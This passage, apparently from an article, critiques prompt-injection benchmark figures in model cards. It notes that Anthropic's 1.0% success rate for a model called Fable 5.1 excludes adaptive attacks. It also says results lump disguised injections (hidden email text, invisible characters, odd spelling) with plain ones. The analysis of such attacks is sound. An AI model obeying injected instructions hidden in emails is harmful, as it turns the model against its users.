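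Anthropic also reports results only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted, so an attacker who adapted their attacks to Fable 5.1 could probably achieve a success rate above 1.0%.

Neither company's benchmark result separates disguised attacks from plain ones. Anthropic's card illustrates prompt injection with an email containing hidden text, much like the stranger's, but the figures don't show how often such an email works. Any attempts in which competitors used invisible characters or unusual spelling are counted together with requests in plain English.
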